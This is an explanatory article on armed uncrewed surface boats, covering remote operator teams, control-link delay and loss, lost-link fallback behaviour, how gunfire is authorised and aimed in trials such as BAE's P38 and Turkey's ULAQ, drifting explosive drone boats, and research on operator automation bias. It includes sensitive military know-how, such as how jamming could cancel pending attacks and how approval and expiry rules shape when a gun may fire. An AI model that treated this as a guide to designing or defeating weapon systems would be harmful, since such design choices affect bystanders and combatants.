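Two people ashore run Singapore's MARSEC boat from the Maritime Security Task Force's operating centre. According to Tham, one operator sets the mission and plots the course. A team leader controls the gun and the other payloads, which include a loudhailer and a laser dazzler, a bright light that temporarily disorients people. The gun can fire warning shots and shots meant to hit.

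This arrangement frees the gunner from steering. But the gunner is also the team leader, so at the tensest point of a patrol the leader is busy with the gun camera and has little attention left for navigation.

The crewed ships that do the same patrols have 23 people aboard. Comparing that crew with a pair of operators ashore somewhat overstates the difference in staffing, because the 23 include people who are off watch and asleep, while the pair must hand over to another pair when their watch ends. With eight-hour watches, a boat at sea around the clock would need six operators a day, as well as the people who fuel and repair it.

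Israel has had the Seagull in service since 2017, according to Shephard's *Seagull benefits from new onboard technologies*. Elbit Systems offers to put its control station on a mothership, in a headquarters or in a land vehicle, and one station can control two boats. Turkey's ULAQ has a mobile coastal control station that also fits on a vehicle or a ship. An operator there can steer the boat directly or monitor it while it runs by itself, according to Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*.

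British K3s can also work from a mothership, as the December launch from HMS Stirling Castle showed. The Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) allows a control centre to be ashore or afloat, so the people controlling a K3 need not be on the ship that launched it. The squadron has 180 people for its 20 boats, or nine per boat, but that figure presumably includes engineers and headquarters staff.

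The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024), a voluntary British code for uncrewed vessels, divides the roles further. A master has overall command, a remote operator navigates, and a payload operator works the equipment under the master's orders. A less qualified watchkeeper can relieve the master or the remote operator for short periods, but may handle collision avoidance only in daylight, in good visibility and in open water with little traffic. The payloads in the code are equipment such as sonars and underwater robots. On an armed boat, the same structure would put the gunner under a commander with no equipment of their own to operate, which MARSEC's team of two cannot do.

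The code also allows only one control centre to command a boat at a time. This matters at launch and recovery, when someone on deck may steer with a handheld console before passing control to the main station. Without a strict handover procedure, each operator could believe the other was in charge.

### Training, and teams with several boats

MARSEC's operators train for about three months. Tham interviewed two of them. One was already a weapons specialist and spent the time learning to drive a small craft and follow the rules of the road. The other was a conscript. Three months may well be enough to learn software-assisted navigation, but Tham does not say how much of the course covers the decision to fire.

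Operators also need to understand the control link. Britain's *RO Competency Tables* for remote operators treat monitoring it as a separate function and require candidates to be able to explain the main parts of the communications network. The Ministry of Defence says the Operational Sea Training Authority certifies operators' competence in the armed forces. International standards are still provisional. The ordinary seafarers' standards assume a person aboard the ship, but the Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* notes that, for now, governments may consider them for jobs in remote control centres.

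A team that controls several boats must also divide its attention. Suppose each boat needs one operator's full attention a tenth of the time, at moments unrelated to the needs of the others. The probability that at least two of n boats need it at once is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

A single operator would have to neglect at least one boat 1% of the time when controlling two boats, 5% with four, and 19% with eight, which is a full Albatros-S group.

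Even that is optimistic, because boats working together tend to meet the same fishing fleet or the same jamming, and an enemy who attacks one will probably attack the other. If two boats always needed attention at the same moments, the 1% would become 10%. An operator can let one boat slow down while dealing with the other, but this won't delay an approaching attacker.

Under the International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a control centre approved for one ship may need a review of the assumptions behind that approval before it takes on another. The centre also needs a separate minimum-crew document for each ship and a plan for sharing watches among the ships. The British industry code identifies fatigue as a further risk, particularly between midnight and six in the morning and around shift changes.

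### Radio, satellite and delay

A direct radio link works roughly as far as the two antennas can "see" each other over the curve of the Earth. In nautical miles, with the antenna heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, the usual approximation is:

range = 2.2 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A boat with its antenna 3 metres above the water can reach a ship's antenna at 25 metres from about 15 nautical miles away. An aircraft relaying the signal from 1,000 metres would extend the range to about 73 nautical miles. A low attack boat with its antenna at half a metre has a range of under 13 nautical miles to the same ship.

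Satellite links work beyond the horizon and allow an operator to sit on another continent, but they usually add delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, and back down. With satellites in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, the trip takes a few thousandths of a second. Compressing the video and passing it through ground networks adds more delay with either kind of satellite.

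If the picture takes one second to reach the operator, a boat travelling at 40 knots moves about 20 metres in that time. If the operator takes another second to react and the command takes half a second to arrive, the boat has covered 51 metres by the time the rudder moves. At 10 knots it would have covered only 13, so slowing down is a good way to deal with a poor link.

Delay also affects gunnery. A target crossing at 30 knots moves 15 metres in a second, more than the length of most speedboats, so with a one-second delay a gunner who aims at the middle of the target on the screen will hit the water behind it. People can learn to aim ahead by a fixed amount, but a delay that varies between half a second and a second and a half is much harder to correct for. The order to cease fire also arrives late. With the same two-and-a-half-second loop, a gun firing 600 rounds a minute would fire 25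 more rounds after someone on the target boat raised their hands.

Engineers can reduce the effect of link delay on aiming by putting the tracking and aiming software on the boat, so that it can use sensor data immediately, and having the operator only choose the target and approve the attack. Delay therefore gives them a reason to automate tracking and aiming even when nobody wants to remove the person from the decision.

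### Detecting a lost link

The control link can fail because a jammer overpowers the signal, the boat crosses the radio horizon, or a wave breaks an antenna. Ynet's *Israel turns to naval drones as Iran war exposes maritime vulnerabilities* (2026) lists communications among the main remaining technical challenges for such boats, along with endurance and navigation under jamming. ULAQ's link has anti-jamming features as well as encryption, which stops an enemy from giving the boat orders but not from blocking the operator's signal.

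The boat needs a way to distinguish a failed link from an operator who is not sending commands. A common method is a heartbeat, a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals. If enough heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the software treats the link as lost.

The number of missed heartbeat signals that should count as a lost link is a compromise between false alarms and slow reactions. If the control station sends one heartbeat a second and one in ten is lost at random, a boat that treated the link as lost after three consecutive misses would raise about three false alarms an hour. Ten consecutive misses would practically never happen by chance, but at 40 knots the boat would travel over 200 metres before reacting.

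A partial failure of the link is harder to handle than a complete one. Video may still reach the operator when commands no longer reach the boat, so the operator sees a normal picture and gives orders that have no effect. The video can also fail while commands still get through, leaving the operator to control the boat without seeing its surroundings. Under the British code, the lost-link procedure applies only when every link that could carry an emergency-stop command has failed. It therefore does not apply to a boat that loses its radio but keeps a working satellite connection, although the operator may have a slower and poorer picture.

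### Waiting, then doing something

Most interruptions are short, so it makes sense to wait before stopping the boat. Under the British code, a boat that can still sense its surroundings should immediately take a safe course at a safe speed and signal appropriately, which gives the control station time to restore contact. If the link does not return within an "appropriate grace time", the boat should make an emergency stop, which means reducing propulsion to a level unlikely to cause damage. It might also drop anchor. A boat that has lost its link and can't sense its surroundings should stop at once.

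The code does not specify how long the grace time should be, and the right length depends on location. A minute at safe speed may be harmless in open water but far too long in a harbour.

A stop is only one possible end to the wait. Navies can also program the boat to hold its position, return, or continue the mission, and each choice has different consequences:

| Behaviour | Other traffic | Risk of capture | Weapon |
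|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The boat is predictable but may block a channel | High near an enemy, who has time to reach it | A loaded weapon stays at sea with nobody in control |
| Return | The boat crosses traffic unsupervised | Falls as the boat leaves the enemy's area | A loaded weapon heads for a friendly port or ship |
| Continue the mission | The boat sails unsupervised for longer | May rise if the route leads towards the enemy | Depends on whether the software may still fire |
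| Stop the engine | The boat drifts and others must avoid it | High, because anyone can tow it away | An explosive charge may remain dangerous |
| Sink or self-destruct | A wreck, or a blast near passing vessels | Low if it works | Destroyed, or lost on the seabed |

Returning is often the best choice in a jammed area, since it takes the boat back towards a place where the link worked. It is more complicated when the boat has to return to a mothership. A mothership travelling at 15 knots moves 15 nautical miles in an hour, which is the whole radio range in the earlier example, so the boat could reach the stored meeting point and still be out of contact. Returning by the direct route also shows an enemy roughly where the mothership is.

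To hold position or return, the boat must determine where it is. A jammer that blocks the control link may also block satellite navigation, forcing the boat to estimate its position from its speed and heading or from inertial sensors. These estimates get worse with time. The British code therefore calls for at least three independent sources of position, so that the boat can still navigate safely after losing two.

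Civilian and military interests differ most over whether a boat should stop when it loses its control link. For a survey boat off the English coast, stopping is usually the cautious choice, and the worst likely result is an expensive tow. An armed boat that stops near an enemy coast can be captured, along with its sensors, software and weapon. A navy may reasonably prefer it to keep moving, but then an armed boat is under way among other vessels with no human lookout.

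### Civilian codes and warships

The IMO code is broader than the British one and leaves more to the designer. A ship that can no longer operate within its set limits enters what the code calls a "fallback state". A ship can have several of these states, for different failures. Designers have to define in advance how the ship enters and leaves each one, and be able to test this. In a fallback state, the ship should respond in a way that avoids harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea.

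The IMO code excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it does not bind navies. It is voluntary even for the cargo ships it covers, which the US Coast Guard (2026) describes as those of 500 gross tonnage or more. The resolution adopting the code invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.

The British industry code has no legal force either. Its ninth version, now called the *Guide to Best Practice*, replaced the 2024 edition, according to the Society of Maritime Industries' Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG). The Ministry of Defence calls the group's guidance useful but "designed for civilian shipping" and treats its own guide as authoritative for defence. The ministry contributed to the industry code and still borrows heavily from it, including for operator training. It says an uncrewed boat should meet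 the intent of the safety rules at least as well as a conventional crewed vessel would. It also asks for more evidence of safety for boats that operate far from their operators or with little or no communication.

The IMO code has a problem that applies equally to navies. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, worked from an advanced draft and argued that the code's demand for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of "autonomous", which involves operation without human intervention. The two are compatible while somebody is watching and could step in, but nobody can do so once the link fails. The IMO holds the master responsible for the ship at all times, even from ashore, but a master without a link can only rely on instructions approved earlier.

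### Continuing to sail and continuing to fire

Designers can build an armed surface drone that keeps navigating but locks its gun when it loses its control link.

Loss of the control link is easy to handle when a person fires the gun by remote control, because the gun doesn't fire if the trigger command can't reach the boat. The one problem is a link that fails in the middle of a burst. If "start firing" and "cease firing" are separate commands, the gun could keep shooting because the second never arrived. The safer design requires a continuous firing signal and stops the gun as soon as that signal is lost.

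The problem is harder when software fires after a person has approved the target, as in BAE's trial with its P38 boat. An operator might approve an attack on a speedboat, and the link might fail three seconds later while the software is still waiting for a clear shot. The designer then has several choices for the pending authorisation:

- Cancel it. No attack goes ahead without a working link, but an enemy can call off an attack by jamming the boat for a few seconds.
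- Suspend it until the link returns. The operator should then have to approve again, because otherwise the boat might fire before anyone had seen a current picture.
- Let it expire after a fixed time. This rides out brief interruptions, though even in ten seconds a boat at 30 knots moves about 150 metres and may end up beside a ferry.
- Keep it in force until the attack is over. Jamming can no longer protect the target, but nor can the operator if it turns out to be the wrong boat.

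A reasonable argument for the last choice is that a person did approve the target, and many weapons cannot be recalled once fired. But a shell is in the air for seconds, while a boat could act on an approval hours later, when the target may have surrendered or mixed with other traffic. The most defensible compromise seems to be a short expiry time, with a rule that cancels the approval if the software loses track of the target. This still leaves a few seconds in which the boat can fire and nobody can stop it.

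Elbit made the best-known public claim about operating without a link, for its Seagull boat. On 22 March 2021, it announced a new navigation system and a new panoramic camera system with automatic target recognition, and claimed that the boat could "autonomously complete missions even without communications with the control station" (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2021).

The announcement does not mention the gun or what happens to a pending authorisation. Seagull's missions include hunting mines and surveying the seabed, and a boat can finish a survey without a link and without harming anyone. On a security patrol, "complete" might only mean following the rest of the route. Elbit's product page calls the 12.7 mm weapon "remote controlled", which suggests it needs an operator, but the page gives no rule for a lost link. The 2021 claim is therefore good evidence that Elbit designed Seagull to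 keep sailing without a link, but it does not show whether the gun can fire without one.

The published descriptions of the other boats are no more helpful on this point. Tham's article on MARSEC covers the people who control the gun but not what the gun or the boat does when the link is lost. Baird Maritime's review of ULAQ describes the protected link but not what happens if the protection fails. The British guide, a safety document, counts weapons among the hazards that affect a boat's risk category but sets no rule for an attack that somebody has already approved. A navy could publish such a rule in one sentence without revealing a frequency or a grace time, but it might hesitate because an enemy who learned that jamming cancels an attack would have a strong reason to jam.

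### Boats found adrift

Fishermen, beachgoers and coast guards have found several explosive boats that nobody was controlling, mostly on or near the Turkish coast. In July 2024 the Turkish authorities found a jet ski carrying explosives and cameras near Çatalca. Another explosive drone came ashore at Uzunkum Beach near Istanbul on 11 June 2025, and the navy's bomb-disposal team removed it, according to NV's *Ukrainian drone washed ashore in Turkey* (2025).

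On the night of 30 September 2025, Turkish fishermen found a Ukrainian Magura off the town of Çarşıbaşı with its explosives still aboard. TWZ's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey* puts it 900 miles from Ukrainian-held territory, but the figure is probably in kilometres, since the Black Sea is only about 730 miles long. Experts came from Istanbul that night and judged it safer to deal with the boat at sea than to move it, the regional governor said in Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Lost Magura Drone Destroyed in Turkey*. Turkey then destroyed it. About a week later, a second sea drone appeared off the same stretch of coast, and the coast guard closed the water within 3.5 miles of it, RBC-Ukraine (2025) reported.

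In March 2026 an American-made AEGIR-W, a 10-metre boat that can carry 300 kg, washed up on Turkey's Black Sea coast. Turkish accounts said it had a technical fault or lost communication, then probably drifted for a long time, according to Militarnyi's *US AEGIR naval drone washes ashore on Türkiye's Black Sea coast*. In May a fisherman found another boat in a sea cave in Greece. DW reported that a Greek military source thought it resembled a Magura. Experts had to make its explosives safe before taking it to Athens.

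The origin of some of these boats is in dispute. A person quoted by Kyiv Post doubted that a drone recovered in Turkey in 2024 worked, and suggested that Russia might have planted it to make Ukraine look like a danger to shipping. He compared it with an object found earlier in Romania, which had a Starlink satellite dish and a type of Soviet missile warhead that he said Ukraine does not have. This was speculation, and it applies much less to the Çarşıbaşı boat, which had Ukrainian markings and was a known Ukrainian type.

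These cases can't all be counted as lost-link failures. Engine trouble, battle damage or an empty tank can also leave a boat adrift, even while its operator still has a working link. The finds don't give a failure rate either, because nobody outside Ukraine's services can say how many boats they launched or how many sank unseen. The cases do show that an attack boat can stay afloat after its mission with a live charge aboard. If these boats had a self-destruct or self-sinking system, it didn't work.

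A stopped boat can also drift a long way. Even at half a knot it covers 12 nautical miles a day, enough to cross from Crimea to the coast near Trabzon in about four weeks. An emergency stop that looks safe at first may therefore leave the explosives in another country's fishing grounds a month later. A timer that blew up the boat would prevent this but might kill a fisherman who had tied a rope to it. Making the charge safe and then flooding the hull would be better, if the boat still had power and the mechanism worked.

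An unresponsive boat may also be captured. In the same week as the Çarşıbaşı find, TWZ also reported on a video purportedly showing a Magura in Russian hands. Even when a friendly state finds the boat, its legal status can be unclear. According to the British guide, the Ministry of Defence was still awaiting legal advice on whether an unresponsive boat counts as a vessel or as equipment for salvage purposes.

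### If the mothership sinks

In October 2026 the US Navy sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with an aircraft-carrier strike group for the first time. In November, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the question of what happens to drones if the ship controlling them is lost. The acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, had said, "Imagine having more guns out there", but the navy had not identified the vessel or its payload.

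Distance makes the question more pressing for some navies than for others. Ukraine can launch boats from its own coast. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US chief of naval operations, pointed out that this would be much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. Small boats need a ship to carry them that far, and an enemy that can't find the boats may attack the ship instead.

Unlike jamming, the sinking of the mothership cuts the link to every boat it controlled at once, and no grace time will bring the operators back. Boats programmed to return to the mothership become dangerous, because they would converge on water that may be full of survivors, whom radar and cameras can easily miss. A boat that stopped at a distance could help. The British guide, discussing people in distress generally, suggests that an uncrewed boat might hold its position and act as a communications hub for rescuers.

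Another ship or a shore station could take command only if the fleet had prepared for it. The new operators would need a compatible console, the encryption keys and recent information about each boat's position, fuel and ammunition. ULAQ's link allows only the boat's own station to operate it. This is good protection against hijacking, but if that station were lost, no one could command the boat unless the navy kept a duplicate station.

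If the mothership sinks, a backup station has to take control of the boat without the usual handover, in which one station gives up control and the other accepts it. But if the mothership is still afloat and has only lost its antenna, two crews may soon be giving the same boat different orders. To prevent this, the boat could accept a designated backup station after a set period of silence from the original station, then ignore the original until the backup hands control back.

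The replacement operators should not inherit an authorisation to attack, because they have not seen the target and may have no record of why the first crew judged it hostile. The safest rule is that every pending authorisation lapses when the ship that issued it is lost, and the new crew reassesses the target using current information. Under this rule, however, an enemy who sinks one ship also stops all its boats from firing until the takeover is complete, probably in the middle of a battle. A commander who expects that might be tempted to let the boats keep firing without anyone in control.

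## From detecting a target to firing at it

An attack with a drone boat's gun has about ten steps: detecting a contact, tracking it, classifying it, judging whether it is hostile, warning it, authorising the attack, aiming, firing, checking the result and ceasing fire. A sailor on a crewed patrol boat can look over the rail at any point and notice something the gun camera missed, but a drone's operator has only the sensors to rely on.

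In BAE Systems' live-fire trial with the P38, which Bahtic reported in November 2026, a person decided to attack, and software then aimed and fired the gun. The early steps looked much like those on any boat with a remote weapon station.

### Detecting and tracking

A contact usually appears first as a radar echo. Nautomate, the control system on the P38, plots it on an electronic chart along with AIS reports and obstacles the cameras have found. According to BAE Systems, the operator can compare the chart with live video overlaid with information.

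The gun mount has its own cameras, with a narrower view. On BAE's older test boat, the P950, the MSI Seahawk mount had a thermal imager, a low-light television camera and a laser rangefinder, according to Janes' *P950 unmanned testbed set for weapon firings*. To inspect a contact through these cameras, an operator has to point the gun at it, and the contact's crew may notice. Singapore's MARSEC also has a Toplite camera system, which Naval News lists separately from the gun, so its operators can presumably look at a boat without aiming the gun at it.

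Software can also determine where the operator looks first. FN, the maker of the deFNder gun mount, offers the option of connecting it to sensors that detect laser beams or small-arms fire, so that the mount turns towards the source. This saves time under attack, but the operator first sees something a machine has already marked as suspicious.

A video tracker then keeps the contact in view. MSI-Defence Systems' *MSI-DS SEAHAWK LW A1* lists one for a larger mount in the Seahawk family. In a typical tracker, the operator marks a boat on the screen, and the software finds the same pattern in each new frame and turns the mount to follow it. This works well for a single boat on open water. When two similar boats cross, the tracker may follow the wrong one, and the operator may not notice because the box marking the target stays on the screen throughout.

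### Judging whether a boat is hostile

Classification software can label the contact a motor boat, but the operator still has to work out what its crew intends, and the camera picture may not help much. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a two-degree view covers a width of 35 metres at 1 km, which gives 55 pixels per metre. At that scale, a person's shoulders are about 27 pixels wide, and a rifle barrel and a fishing rod are each one pixel thick. At 500 metres, everything is twice as wide on the screen. A longer lens would show more detail, but spray, haze and video compression would remove some of it.

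Operators therefore also judge by behaviour, such as whether the boat turns towards a ship or ignores a call. Software can flag the same behaviour, but nearly all its alarms would be false because attackers are so rare. About 1,000 vessels pass through the Singapore Strait each day. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, operators would get about ten false alarms a day and might wait years for a real attack.

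The gun and missile systems on the US Navy's 2019 test boat used video and infrared to pick out targets automatically, alert the operator and provide fire control, according to *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (2019) from NSWCDD, the Navy's surface-weapons laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia. In a demonstration at Camp Lejeune that July, the boat located potential threats by itself while operators decided whether to engage them.

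Bob Gripshover, the boat's technical programme manager, wanted to automate "enough of the kill chain" for the operators and the boat to deal with several incoming threats at once. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. He left a person to decide on each target and when to engage it: "We're not trying to develop weapons where the machine is in control."

The P38's live-fire run was a weak test of the operator's ability to identify targets, because the target had been set up for the trial and the operator presumably knew what to look for.

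### Warning the other boat

A warning gives an innocent crew the chance to turn away, and the operator can learn something about a crew's intentions from how they respond. Singapore has described this step in more detail than the other navies. Besides its loudhailer and dazzler, MARSEC carries a siren, a strobe light and a searchlight. According to MINDEF, navigation can be autonomous, but people control operational systems such as audio warnings remotely. A person also fires the gun, for both warning shots and what Tham calls "engagement shots".

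A boat approaching at 30 knots from 1 km away arrives in about 65 seconds. If the operator spends 20 seconds on two spoken warnings, 10 on the dazzler, and 10 on a warning shot and a pause to see its effect, about 25 seconds remain and the boat is about 380 metres away. Software that speeds up tracking and aiming gives the operator more time for warnings, but a navy could equally use the time saved to shoot earlier.

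There are also ways to stop a boat without shooting at it. In 2023 BAE showed a Nautomate speedboat with a net for snaring other vessels' propellers (Salerno-Garthwaite, 2023, *DSEI 2023*).

Bahtic mentions no warning in the P38 trial. Taken literally, the restriction to one designated target would rule out warning shots, because they have to miss. A navy using the system for patrols would therefore need a separate command for warning shots or a gunner who could take over.

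MINDEF and Tham have said that people operate the weapon on the MARSEC boats, though another official's remark suggests that software may do more than navigate. Colonel Thung Yee Meng, who commands the flotilla that operates the boats, told reporters that the navy had been validating their navigation and "engagement algorithms", according to Janes. The phrase could refer to programs for intercepting a vessel or for aiming the gun, so it is too vague to outweigh the plainer statements from MINDEF and Tham.

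### Aiming and firing

Once the operator has approved an attack, a person or a machine has to aim the gun where the target will be when the bullets arrive. A 12.7 mm bullet, the usual calibre on these drones, takes about a second and a half to travel 1 km. In that time a target boat crossing at 30 knots moves 23 metres, and gravity pulls the bullet about 10 metres below the line of the barrel. The drone is also rolling, and an aiming error of one degree moves the shot 17 metres at that range.

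Stabilisation removes most of the roll, and a ballistic computer uses the range and the target's movement to work out how far ahead and how high to aim. Some makers also partly automate the moment of firing. According to Defense Advancement's *New Remote Controlled Weapon Station for Light Boats*, the operator of SHARK, a small mount for light boats, presses the trigger, and the software then predicts the target's path and lines up the shot. This makes the trigger press closer to a request to fire.

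In the P38 trial, the operator's last reported action before firing was to give approval, and the software carried out the remaining steps. BAE reported direct hits from about 1 km. A former Royal Marine operating the same weapon station manually had to get within about 500 metres for comparable results. BAE also reported that the software needed less ammunition to hit the target and maintained its performance at speed in rough water.

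The difference in range implies a large gain in accuracy. Suppose the shots scatter evenly around the target, with a typical angular error of σ radians both horizontally and vertically. If the target has a visible area A and is small compared with the scatter, the share of rounds that hit at range R is roughly:

p = A / (2πσ²R²)

Achieving the same hit rate at twice the range therefore requires half the angular error. For a target 5 metres long and 2 metres high, an error of 3 thousandths of a radian at 1 km gives about one hit in six rounds. A gunner with twice that error would hit as often at 500 metres, but only about once in 23 rounds at 1 km. These error figures are invented because BAE has published no hit rates, but its two distances would imply that the less accurate gunner needs about four times as much ammunition at the same range.

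### Checking the result and ceasing fire

After a burst, the operator looks for splashes, smoke, a change of speed or people in the water. Software can measure whether the target is still moving, but a boat may keep going after its crew have given up because the throttle is still open. Raised hands are hard to see at 1 km because they fill only a few pixels and the gun shakes the image.

The smallest Seahawk typically holds 200 rounds of 12.7 mm ammunition, according to MSI-Defence Systems' *MSI-DS SEAHAWK MWS A1*. At 600 rounds a minute, the gun would fire them all in 20 seconds. A designer could therefore limit each approval to one short burst. The operator would have time to see the effect of one burst before approving another, but the target would also have time to shoot back.

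BAE Systems has not said how bursts ended in the trial or whether the operator could interrupt one. Nautomate has an emergency stop for the operator, but BAE lists it with geofencing among the vessel's safety features and does not say whether it also stops the gun.

### The gaps in BAE's evidence

The live firing succeeded on two consecutive days, but BAE did not say how many runs there were. The number matters because even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. The published account also omits the target's size and movement, the number of rounds and the calibre. The calibre can't be inferred from the mount's name, because the smallest Seahawk accepts two sizes of machine gun or a 40 mm grenade launcher (Naval News, *BAE Systems Completes P950 RIB USV Trials with MSI RWS*).

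The comparison with the former marine depends heavily on what "manually" meant. MSI sells Seahawk mounts with built-in trackers and ballistic computers. If the marine fired without them, the trial mostly confirmed that a fire-control computer aims more accurately than an unaided gunner, which navies have long known. If he had them, BAE's software added something new. It also matters whether he was aboard or worked through a delayed video link. He was only one gunner, so his result is weak evidence of how a trained navy team would have done.

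The account gives the least detail on the safety claim, which is that the gun fires only at the designated target. To show this, the testers would have to give the gun something else to hit. They could run a second boat of the same type across the path of the first, drift a dummy fishing boat into the line of fire, or have the operator withdraw approval at the last moment. They would then count how often the system held fire. BAE has not reported using decoys or simulated bystanders, or any case in which the system held fire. The restriction may work perfectly, but there is no public evidence that anyone has tested it in these ways.

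BAE also said that it integrated and prepared the system within a few days, but the partners already had relevant experience. MSI and BAE had worked together on a Seahawk for the P950 since 2018, and in 2024 BAE was already planning to show Nautomate on a P38 in Malaysia, according to Shephard's *World Defense Show 2024* (2024). A navy working with an unfamiliar boat and gun would probably need longer.

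### Earlier firings

Turkey's ULAQ fired live weapons five years before the P38, in an easier test. Its target in May 2021 was stationary, on a small island off Antalya, 4 km from the boat. The target reflected laser light, which suits the laser-guided Cirit missile, and navy ships and aircraft had cleared the area, after notices had gone out weeks earlier, according to Naval News' *Turkey’s ULAQ USCV hits the target during Denizkurdu 2021 exercise* (2021). Janes' *Turkey’s ULAQ USV completes first live firing trial* reports that two missiles with live warheads hit, with the boat under the control of a command station in a van. (Naval News describes a single live missile on 27 May, and one with telemetry the day before.)

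Naval News also writes that ULAQ "designated the target itself" while moving at high speed. With laser-guided weapons, designating a target usually means pointing a laser at it, so the phrase probably means that the boat used its own laser, without help from an aircraft or another ship, and not that it chose what to attack. The cleared range held only one target, so the boat didn't have to choose between targets. The makers' release, Meteksan Defence's *World’s first laser guided missile system integrated armed unmanned surface vehicle ‘ULAQ’*, says that the boat's sensors detected the target and that its artificial intelligence makes it more than a remotely controlled craft, but it doesn't say that software authorised the shot.

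ULAQ's gun tests followed in January 2022, but there is little public evidence for them. Sariibrahimoglu's *Turkey test fires 12.7 mm RCWS integrated into armed unmanned surface vessel* quotes the makers as saying that the boat had completed all its tests, including firing. Neither that article nor Shephard's *Ulaq test-fires 12.7mm RWS* gives a range, target or hit rate, or identifies who aimed the gun.

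Early tests of BAE's P950 used moving targets but no live fire from the boat. MSI-Defence Systems' *MSI-DS at Commando Warrior* describes firing trials of the gun system in February 2019 and an exercise in March in which the mount acquired and tracked manoeuvring boats in rough water and carried out simulated engagements. Janes reported that the first live firings from the P950 were due in August, at a range in south-west Scotland. They probably took place, since Salerno-Garthwaite mentions live-fire trials of BAE's autonomous systems under the Royal Navy, but does not name the boat.

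The P950's software could position the boat in relation to a threat, but BAE Systems (2019) promised that an operator would always make "the final decision on engagement and targeting". The company has since let software point the gun, so the P38 trial is consistent with that promise only if "targeting" means choosing the target and not also pointing the gun.

| Trial | Weapon | Target | Person's part | Software's part |
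|---|---|---|---|---|
| P950, March 2019 | 12.7 mm gun, simulated fire | Manoeuvring boats | Final decision on engagement and targeting | Positioning the boat |
| US Navy boat, July 2019 | .50 calibre gun and Hellfire missile launcher; no shots reported | Potential threats off Camp Lejeune | Deciding whether and when to engage | Search, alerts, fire control |
| ULAQ, May 2021 | Cirit missiles | Stationary, on an island at 4 km | Controlling the boat from a van | Unclear |
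| ULAQ, January 2022 | 12.7 mm gun | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| P38, reported November 2026 | Gun on a Seahawk mount | At about 1 km, type not reported | Identifying and authorising | Aiming and firing |

None of the published accounts of these trials describes software authorising an attack. They also do not specify what an operator's approval covered, except for BAE's statement about a single designated target.

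### One target or many, and for how long

The narrowest approval covers one designated target. A standing approval for any boat that fits a description leaves the choice of targets to software. At the 1% error rate in the earlier example, a standing approval in the Singapore Strait would expose ten innocent vessels to attack in one day.

Even an approval limited to a single target can end up applying to another boat. The approval is attached to a track that the software updates many times a second, and the tracker can jump from one boat to another when two cross. A rule that cancels the approval when the software loses the target would not help, because the track continues without a break. It would be safer to suspend the approval whenever another vessel comes close enough to be confused with the target, and to have the operator mark the target again afterwards.

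An approval also becomes less reliable the longer the software waits to fire. If the operator approves an attack on a speedboat that is 1 km away and crossing at 30 knots, and the software waits 30 seconds for a steadier shot, the speedboat will have moved about 460 metres. If the drone has not moved, the line of fire will have swung by 25 degrees. A 12.7 mm bullet that misses can travel more than 6 km, and a ferry that was well clear of the line of fire when the operator approved the attack may now be 3 km directly behind the speedboat. The people in the speedboat may also have thrown their weapons overboard. The software can therefore attack the right boat, with the tracker and gun working properly, in circumstances the operator did not approve.

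If the speedboat had been heading straight for the drone, it would now be about 540 metres away and nearly twice as wide on the screen. The operator could see much more than when they first gave approval, which is a good reason to ask them again.

A navy could set the expiry time from the distances involved. If the operator has checked that the water is clear for m metres around the target, and the target and a bystander can close on each other at v metres per second, the check stays valid for:

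t = m / v

If a target moving at 30 knots is 100 metres from a fishing boat coming towards it at 10 knots, the gap closes at about 21 metres per second, so the approval to fire should last about five seconds.

The main objection to such a short approval is that it makes the operator the bottleneck. An operator who needs three seconds to look at the picture and approve could keep one approval in force but not two, so a navy facing four attacking boats would need four operators or longer approvals. This is close to the problem Gripshover described. One answer is to have the software monitor the margin continuously and request a new approval only when another vessel enters it. The operator would then rely on the software to detect the fishing boat, which its radar may have missed.

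The operator also needs a way to withdraw approval during an attack. If the operator had to hold down a button to send the continuous firing signal that guards against a failed link, releasing the button would stop the firing. At a range of 1 km, only a second and a half of fire would then be too late to stop. BAE has not reported how long an approval lasted on the P38 or how an operator could withdraw it.

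Manufacturers leave room for wider approvals. Navy Leaders' *MSI-DS SEAHAWK COMPACT WEAPON SYSTEM (CWS)* (2023) describes an option "to further automate firing" for uncrewed use of another mount in the family, the Seahawk Compact Weapon System. That could mean the P38 arrangement or something much broader.

### Operators who agree with the machine

All of this assumes that the person who approves an attack has made a judgment. Critics of automated targeting worry that operators will approve whatever the software suggests, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

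Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for automation bias with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had only the instruments. Those without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their accurate instruments contradicted it.

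*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, tested a task closer to the decision to fire. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as hostile or not, then had to say from memory whether an unmarked image was hostile and whether to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

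These participants were not trained gunners, and the memory task left them unsure of their own answers, which makes anyone more open to advice. Experience also seems to affect how much people rely on AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training should therefore help, though a short course might leave operators overconfident in the AI.

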